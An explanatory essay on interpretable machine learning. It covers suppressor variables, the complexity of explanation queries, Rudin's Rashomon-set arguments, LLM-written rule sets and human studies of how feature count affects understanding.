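The correction rightly gives the suppressor a zero. In the simulations, the corrected values correlated with the true values at 0.96 to 0.99. The correction makes little difference when the features are uncorrelated, because it then only multiplies each weight by that feature's variance, which leaves zeros at zero and changes no signs. But Haufe and colleagues say that features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and income and debt in a bank's data probably wouldn't be either.

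However, the corrected values describe the data and no longer how the model works. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the example of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. Its weights are $w=\Sigma_x^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of the two groups. Multiplying these weights by $\Sigma_x$ gives $\mu_+-\mu_-$, the difference between the averages, which anyone can calculate without training a model.

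The numbers a reader needs therefore depend on her question. A man who asks whether his sex affected his diagnosis needs the weight of −20, because the model did subtract 20 units. The corrected value of zero would wrongly suggest that his sex had no effect. A researcher who asks whether men are less likely to have the disease needs the corrected value, since they are not, and the weight of −20 would mislead her.

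This distinction also affects how one should judge post hoc explanations. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) tentatively define importance so that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They prove that several popular methods break this rule, including permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling patients' sex would certainly make the diagnoses worse, so the method correctly shows that the model relies on sex, but it would be wrong to conclude that sex is associated with the disease.

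*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* goes further and says that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because we can easily see what the diagnostic model does with a patient's sex. The mistake comes from treating the weight as a fact about the disease.

Leaving out a feature can cause a similar mistake. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age. Suppose old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. In a model without age, vaccination partly stands in for age and may appear to raise the risk. Adding age may reverse the association. The smaller model is easier to read, but someone who used it to decide whether to get vaccinated could make the wrong choice.

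### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare types of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. For a given question, they call one type more interpretable than another if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type. Their models have yes-or-no features and make a yes-or-no decision.

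Suppose the bank gives 6 points for a steady job, 4 for low debt, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having an old account, and approves anyone with at least 8 points. An applicant with all four has 13 points. Barceló and colleagues would ask the following questions about her:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Losing the job would leave her with 7 points, so one change is enough.
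- What is the smallest sufficient reason, the shortest list of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are? A steady job and low debt guarantee 10 points, and no single fact guarantees 8, so the answer is two.
- If we fix some of the facts, how many of the remaining possible applications would the bank approve? With nothing fixed, it would approve 6 of the 16.

These questions are about particular predictions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the comparison to questions about the whole model, such as which features are enough to determine every decision. The table combines some of the results. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast in every case.

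| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this list a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Number of approved applications | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |
| Smallest set of features that determines every decision | Hard (coNP-complete) | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |

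The results mostly support the common view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the decision is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for one with 6. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) also considers how much of an input could change without altering the decision, and this too is easier to answer for linear models and trees. But whether linear models are more interpretable than trees depends on the question.

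The smallest set of facts that guarantees a linear model's decision is easy to find because each feature contributes separately. A computer can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top until the decision is certain. A decision tree has no such ranking. The path to a decision is always a sufficient reason for it, but may include facts that made no difference. For example, a tree might first ask whether an applicant rents, then reject anyone with two overdue payments whatever the answer. A renter's path includes renting, although the overdue payments alone are enough for rejection. A computer can quickly remove unnecessary facts one at a time, but the remaining set may still not be the smallest, and finding the smallest may require searching a huge number of combinations.

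Counting is easier for trees than for linear models. A group that applicants reach after three different yes-or-no questions contains exactly one eighth of all possible applications, so a computer only has to add up the shares of the approved groups. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of points that reach the cut-off, which is a version of the knapsack problem. This is less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's example, and that a good approximation is fast for any linear model. For neural networks, neither exact counting with such weights nor a good approximation is fast.

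Answering the question about every decision shows that having an old account never affects the bank's decision, even though the feature has a non-zero weight. Without the account, an applicant can have 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 points, and the extra point never lifts anyone over the cut-off. Low debt and owning a home have different weights but the same effect, because the bank approves everyone who has a steady job and at least one of the other two. A tree with three questions would make this obvious.

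Finding such features in a larger linear model can take a computer very long, because it must work out whether any combination of the other features comes close enough to the cut-off for the extra points to matter. For trees and neural networks, the smallest set of features that determines all decisions is easier to find than the smallest reason for a single decision. According to Bassan and colleagues, this is because only one minimal set determines all decisions, consisting of the features that ever make a difference, while the number of equally short reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially with the number of features.

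These results are compatible with Räz's claim that anyone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere, because he is writing about a numerical output, while Bassan and colleagues consider a yes-or-no decision. It is easy to see that an old account adds one point to everybody's score, but much harder to tell from the weights whether that point ever changes a decision. An applicant who learns her score as well as the decision therefore learns the part of the model's output that is easiest to understand.

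We can learn little about small models from complexity results, because these describe how the worst-case computing time grows as models get larger. A model with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer could answer all of these questions by brute force, even for a neural network. The results matter more for a bank that explains a large model to its customers, because it can't give a rejected applicant the shortest reason for the decision if no program can find it in time.

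The measure also ignores what the features mean and how often each input occurs. Consider a rule that approves an application if the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any single answer reverses the decision, so only the complete list of answers guarantees it. A computer can answer every question in the table immediately, yet the rule makes no more sense than the one about the last digit. *Hard to Explain* (2024) addresses part of this problem by studying explanations that account for which inputs are realistic. Barceló and colleagues don't present complexity as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they list its dependence on the chosen question among its limitations.

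### Conditions beyond a low count

None of these arguments gives a maximum number of features, which only experiments with people could establish. They do suggest that a model with few features is understandable to a particular reader if it also meets these conditions:

- She knows what each feature means and, if her task requires it, can trace it back to the original data.
- No feature is itself the output of a model that she cannot follow.
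- The part of the model that she needs is short. For one decision by a tree, that part is a single path, but for the tree's overall behaviour it is every question.
- She can describe the effect of each feature or see it on a graph.
- The features add up, or they interact only through a few simple questions.
- She reads the weights as facts about the model, and looks for other evidence before drawing conclusions about the world.
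- This type of model makes her particular question easy to answer.

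## When is a simple model as accurate as a complex one?

Before the bank gives Dana a readable model, it has to know how much accuracy it would lose. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (models that combine many decision trees), wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this conflict mostly doesn't arise with the kinds of data that banks, courts and hospitals use.

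### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges organisations to replace black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complicated to understand. She thinks post hoc explanations are a poor substitute, because an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the black box 90% of the time, a loan officer can't tell which 10% to ignore.

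Rudin also points to practical problems with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs three facts.

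These advantages matter only if the interpretable model predicts about as well. Rudin finds that it usually does when the data consist of meaningful features. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models often take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies would struggle to charge for a model that anybody can copy onto a card.

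Rudin's idea of a simple model seems broader than Breiman's was. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman had in mind only linear models and the trees produced by CART, his 1984 algorithm. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall, which newer algorithms can do. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalised additive models, which can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. Her claim about simple models therefore doesn't imply that a plain linear score is accurate enough.

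### Rearrests and loans

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

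CORELS, the algorithm that learned the rule list, minimises the error plus a penalty for each rule, and can prove that no other list scores better. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested such lists on records from Florida in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

A gap of half a point is too small to tell us which is better. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 1,000 test cases. The 95% margin of error is

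$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,000 cases.

A comparison of two models is more precise when both are tested on the same cases, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the second model is right on 715 of the 1,000 cases. It gets 30 cases right that the first gets wrong, and the first gets 15 right that the second gets wrong. The difference is 1.5 points with a margin of about 1.3, so the second model is probably better. If the bank had tested each model on a different 1,000 cases, the margin would have been about 4 points, and a 1.5-point difference would have been only weak evidence that the second model is better.

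The comparison with COMPAS is also weak evidence about complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. A simple model that matches its accuracy shows that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy. The more relevant evidence is her report that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict rearrest about equally well, however researchers define rearrest.

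In 2018, FICO released loan applicants' credit records for a competition to explain black-box models. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, write that the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. They compared seven methods, whose average accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an interpretable two-layer additive model. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a single decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups reached about 72%.

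Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, had noticed the same thing much earlier. He replied to Breiman in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that the case was an exception.

### Intensive care and the New York power grid

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes scorecards that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. In one, being over 80 adds 13 points, being on a ventilator adds 9, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk. The researchers trained the scorecards on a database of 30,238 patients and tested them again on a separate database from other hospitals.

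Accuracy here means AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Variables | AUROC, first database | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scorecard | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS (existing) | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| New scorecard | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II (existing) | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
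| New scorecard | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa (existing) | 142 | Data missing | 0.873 |

The new scorecards beat existing scores of similar size, so better optimisation can make a small model more accurate. But cutting the scorecard from 40 variables to 10 lowered the AUROC by 0.045 on the first database and by 0.020 at the other hospitals. Most of the gain from adding variables came from the first 30 or so. Random forests still scored highest on the first database, but they used around a million parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82. Zhu and colleagues say their scorecards perform on par with black boxes, which is fair only for the larger scorecards.

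Rudin became interested in simple models through a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1880s. In her 2018 paper, she writes that different algorithms performed within 1% of each other when the data was held fixed. Showing simple models to the power company's engineers helped much more than changing algorithms, because the engineers spotted mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it had been generated. She makes a stronger claim in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, where she calls her first black box "a disaster" and says the simple models became far more accurate than the black boxes had ever been.

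The account is good evidence that a readable model can help people repair their data. It doesn't show that simple models then predict better, since a black box might have improved just as much after the same repairs. To test that fairly, researchers would have to retrain both on the repaired data and compare their accuracy.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

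$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all trees up to a certain depth, $\hat L$ is the error on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model in the class with the smallest training error, and $\theta$ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 28% of the bank's past loans and $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 29%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set.

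Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Their first theorem shows what an analyst would gain from one. It assumes that:

- a finite class of simple models, $\mathcal F_1$, is part of a finite class of complex ones, $\mathcal F_2$;
- the loss on any single case is between 0 and $b$;
- at least one simple model has a true error, meaning its average error over all possible cases, within $\gamma$ of the best complex model's.

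With $n$ training cases, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F_1|/\varepsilon)}{2n}}\ \le\ \hat L(\hat f_1)-L(f_2^*)\ \le\ \gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

The training error of the best simple model, $\hat f_1$, is close to the true error of the best complex model, $f_2^*$. Suppose the bank has 10,000 loans and a million candidate simple models, and $\gamma$ is one percentage point. With 95% probability, the simple model's training error is at most 2.2 points above the complex model's true error and at most 3.0 points below it. But nobody can check the third assumption, because it concerns all possible cases.

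A second version accounts for the size of the Rashomon set by assuming that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must have 5,156. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call this example artificial because real simple models aren't a random sample and could all be bad at a task that needs a complex model.

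Instead of random sampling, the third version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and that the loss is bounded and smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If balls of radius $\delta$ are then fitted into the Rashomon set without overlap, each ball contains at least one simple model, so a larger set contains more simple models.

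This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a close simple neighbour. If so, the best complex model has one too, and smoothness already implies that this neighbour is nearly as accurate. A large set of good models leaves more room for imperfect neighbours, but it can't make up for a simple class that is far from all of them.

A model that is "simple" in the sense of these theorems may also be hard to read. An approximation result listed by Semenova, Rudin and Parr implies that a function with only ten different values can stay within 0.05 of any function between 0 and 1. The bank could round its network's estimated default risks into ten bands, but there might be no short description of the applicants in each band.

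### How noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes. For example, two borrowers may submit identical applications, but only one repays because the other later loses a job. The paper's argument has four steps.

First, noise makes a model's measured error less certain. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and noise then flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. Its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. The researchers prove that the variance always rises if each outcome is flipped independently with the same probability, below one half, and at least one model in the class is clearly better than guessing. They prove similar results for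 some less uniform kinds of noise.

Second, higher variance makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones. For a finite class and an error that counts wrong decisions, they prove an upper limit on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error. The main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the good models, $|R|$ is the number of good models, and $\delta$ is now the probability that the limit fails. A higher limit doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger, but in experiments on four data sets the gap did widen as the researchers added noise.

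Third, an analyst who sees this gap switches to simpler models. This step describes what analysts do, so it needs no theorem. When the researchers chose a tree's depth by the tree's accuracy on held-out data, the best depth fell as noise rose.

Fourth, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. The proof covers full decision trees of a fixed depth with yes-or-no features, provided there are not too many features for the depth. It also assumes that every endpoint of every good tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some group of features is too uninformative to produce a good tree alone. Calculations on 19 data sets showed the same pattern for trees or linear models. The analyst may be able to find an even simpler model among this large share of good ones.

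Semenova and colleagues prove directly that noise raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed and affects the features rather than the outcomes, and it excludes models with very large weights.

In the interview with Scallan, Rudin says that these results hold "under very general conditions". The 2023 paper more cautiously says that experiments, more than theorems, support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets. The parts of the argument also don't fit together perfectly, because most of the noise results count wrong decisions, an error that jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the argument with the balls requires a smooth loss.

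The amount of data also matters. With a hundred times as many loans, the term above would be a tenth as large, all else being equal. A bank with millions of records might therefore detect complicated patterns that a bank with 10,000 could not, even though repayment is equally noisy for both. Noise is a reason to try simple models first, but a bank can only find out whether they are accurate enough by comparing them with complex models on held-out loans.

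### Where simple models are less accurate

The argument from noise doesn't apply when the input determines the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin accepts in her 2025 paper that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. But large Rashomon sets can also arise without noise. For example, almost any method can recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images, because the digits are so easy to tell apart.

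A short list of features would be little use for most images, because people don't reason about single pixels. For such data, *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends neural networks with readable intermediate steps, such as comparisons with familiar examples. These networks can be as accurate as black boxes, according to the paper, but they are not small models.

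According to the same survey, greater sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models. The hospital scorecards fit that pattern. Simple models can also lose accuracy on ordinary tables of data. In tests by Singh and colleagues on 65 data sets, linear regression ranked far below the neural network TabPFN. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, but they are evidence against the idea that every simple method does equally well on tables.

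Small models are also likely to be less accurate than complex ones when the task is to imitate another model. The neural network always gives the same application the same answer, so its decisions contain no noise, and they may follow a very complicated rule. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when approximating a fixed model. The bank may find a small model that predicts repayment as well as its network does, but not one that reproduces the network's decisions.

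### Rule sets written by coding agents

One obstacle to interpretable models is the effort of finding good ones. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, gave part of this work to a language model in October 2026. Their system, CLIPPER, adds one rule at a time:

1. It draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
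2. The language model reads them and writes one rule as a short piece of code.
3. The system tests the rule on all the training data, then rejects it or gives it a weight.
4. It updates the importance of each example and starts again.

The finished model adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case, without using the language model. On tables of data, the median number of rules in a set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the settings.

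Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a 1999 algorithm that uses the same loop but finds each rule by a conventional search. With both limited to 100 examples per round and 1,200 training examples in total, the average error on seven data sets was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. SLIPPER did better when it could search all the data, and CLIPPER then stayed ahead only with hints from SLIPPER's search. With 2,000 examples, CLIPPER fell slightly behind.

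The gains on text were much larger. With 750 training examples from spam and review data sets, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%, even though both could test only for the presence of words. The language model's background knowledge probably explains part of CLIPPER's advantage. CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when the researchers replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes.

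General-purpose coding agents can also do the whole task. With 250 training examples, Codex and Claude Code reached error rates of about 23% with their strongest models, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER using a small, cheap model. CLIPPER cost about four cents per run, while four of the larger models cost between 39 cents and just over a dollar. The agents often wrote their own search programs instead of composing rules, and some tried to download existing rule learners.

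These results make it easier to find out whether a short rule set is accurate enough. They don't show that one usually is, because the main comparisons are with other interpretable learners, not the most accurate black boxes.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

A large Rashomon set gives the bank many models to choose from. Newer algorithms can list every good sparse tree for some data sets, and one such list for the rearrest data contains 1,365 trees. An expert can search such a list for a tree that makes sense to her or treats groups more equally, while giving up little or no accuracy.

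But the models in the set may disagree about which features matter. In the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues measured the permutation importance of three features, shown here as the percentage rise in each model's loss:

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
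| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The last two models are the easiest to read, but they give opposite impressions. A lender using logistic regression might tell a customer that she was using too much of her available credit, while a lender using the additive model could say that this feature hardly mattered. Both would be describing their own models correctly, but neither could claim to have found what makes people default.

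Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring a feature's importance across all the good models and across resampled versions of the data. A feature may matter in all of the good models, some of them, or none. These measurements give a researcher a better idea of what the data support, but the bank still has to choose a model. The good models can also disagree about individual applicants. Dana could then reasonably ask why the bank chose a model that rejects her when an equally accurate one would have approved her.

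## Do people understand models with fewer features better?

When several models are equally accurate, the bank may choose the one with the fewest features because it expects its loan officers to understand it best. Experiments with several thousand people partly support this expectation. People predict a smaller model's output more accurately, at least when they can see how the model works, and they take longer to work through larger models. But there is little evidence that people make better decisions with a smaller model.

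### Pricing apartments with the help of a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model. The smaller version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

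The larger version used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

The researchers randomly divided the first experiment's 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model and not from its predictions.

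After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. They first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between them and the other three groups, so a typical member of this group did better than roughly four fifths of the others. Seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them, and people who saw all eight did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. The statistics also imply that the number of features made about four times as much difference when the weights were visible as when they were hidden.

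This better understanding did not make people more willing to follow the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. Yet people with the visible two-feature model departed from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a much larger effect is unlikely. Having any model mattered far more, since people without one made much worse estimates.

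The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model when it was wrong. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model prices at

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The researchers had invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but all four groups with a model priced it too high, judging by the much lower estimates of people without one. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction, but this effect was only about 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than their advantage in guessing predictions. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000, but seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction.

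A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case New York's property market had confused people. The results were much the same, and the effect of visible weights on the three-bathroom apartment was slightly larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

The third experiment measured how far people changed their minds. Its 999 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

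$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not differ significantly when the hidden model's predictions were labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model".

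It is less clear whether using fewer features affects how well people correct a model's mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, the number of features had no significant effect in the first experiment, a barely significant one in the second and a clear one in the third (p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still judged that there was no strong effect and left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment.

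### Why visible weights may hide mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the weights corrected the model less. One is information overload, where people see so many numbers that they don't notice how odd the apartment is. The other is that people's final estimates may have been influenced by their earlier guess of the model's prediction, which they could still see. Those who saw the weights had correctly guessed a high figure, while the others had guessed lower because they wrongly expected the model to allow for the strange layout.

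The third experiment fits both explanations. Participants looked at and priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the overload explanation. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and they warned half of the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again stayed nearly 0.4 standard deviations closer to the model's inflated prices if they saw its weights, so the guess on the screen can't fully explain the effect. With the warning, this difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

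This suggests overload but isn't conclusive. Judging by the published statistics, the reduction for the smaller apartment could easily be due to chance. It would also be surprising if two weights and a constant were enough to overload people. Perhaps people find a price more convincing when they can see how it adds up. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood it, and a warning could weaken that effect too. Asking people afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had could help separate the two explanations, because people who were overloaded would often not know, unlike those who were persuaded.

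Either explanation should worry the bank. Suppose a clerk types Dana's income as $480,000 instead of $48,000. An officer adding up Dana's points might approve the loan without noticing the mistake, while an officer who sees only the decision might look at the file more carefully. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own judgement first, and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them.

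Visible weights can still help a person who studies the model in advance. The researchers noticed that the model put a very high value on each extra bathroom, and they used this to design the odd apartments. This would have been harder to discover in a black box.

### Larger models take more work

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) measures a model's size by the number of operations a computer performs to get from an input to the output. Adding features usually increases this number. In a decision tree, the number also depends on the input. In one example, the same tree needs 17 operations for an input that reaches an answer after five levels and 32 for one that takes ten.

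In the study, 1,000 people tried to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, then said what each model would do if one feature changed slightly. The models used two to five features with meaningless names, and half of the correct answers were "yes". The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed an addition test and said they had tried their best.

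| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input correct | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input correct | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and about 25% in the third. For the neural network, the result on the changed input was not significantly better than guessing.

Time clearly increased with the number of operations, and some people spent over half an hour on a neural network. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls as operations increase, but the detailed results show a clear decline only for trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks each covered a narrow range of sizes, so a decline would have been hard to detect.

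The differences between the three types of model are also hard to attribute to size. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart but had to work through the other two using arithmetic, including a final step that the instructions suggested typing into Google. The differences may be partly because people find it easier to follow arrows than to multiply decimals.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, kept the type of model the same. Participants used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the rules in several ways and measured how much longer people took to answer correctly:

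| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 1 to 2 seconds, not significant |

The effects of extra lines and output items were statistically significant in only one of the two settings (meals and medicines). None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think the participants took extra time to avoid mistakes.

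An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that may appear in several rules. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when its conditions were written out in the rules. The researchers had expected the opposite, because naming the concept made the rules shorter. If the bank combined several entries on an application into an unfamiliar "stability index", its model would have fewer features, but officers might need more time to use it. They might get faster once they knew the index well, but the experiment did not test this.

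The size of the whole model may also matter less than the size of the part a reader needs. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 69 people were given 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 endpoints. The most important factor was how far down the tree people had to go to answer the question. This supports the earlier suggestion that a large tree can be easy to use for a single applicant.

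Developers may be able to use such findings to choose better trees. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people used decision trees to learn which patients needed further tests for cancer. The researchers used the results to predict which trees people would understand. In later experiments on Crohn's disease, using these predictions to choose trees significantly improved people's understanding and their classification of patients.

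### Experiments that found no effect of feature count

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was more accurate. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the 1 to 19 features that contributed most to a prediction.

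The researchers found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the better model. They estimated the effect at 0.02 log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of one extra feature, going from 1 feature to 19 would raise a 50% chance of success to 59%. The interval for that chance would run from 37% to 75%, so the study would not rule out a large effect in either direction.

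This result need not contradict the first apartment experiment, because the two studies measured different abilities. A person who can calculate a price from bathrooms and square feet knows what the model will predict, but not whether real buyers would pay that price. Dinu and colleagues accept the earlier finding but question whether being able to predict a model's output is a good substitute for other kinds of understanding. The apartment experiments also give reason to doubt this, since the people who were best at predicting the model's output did not use the model better.

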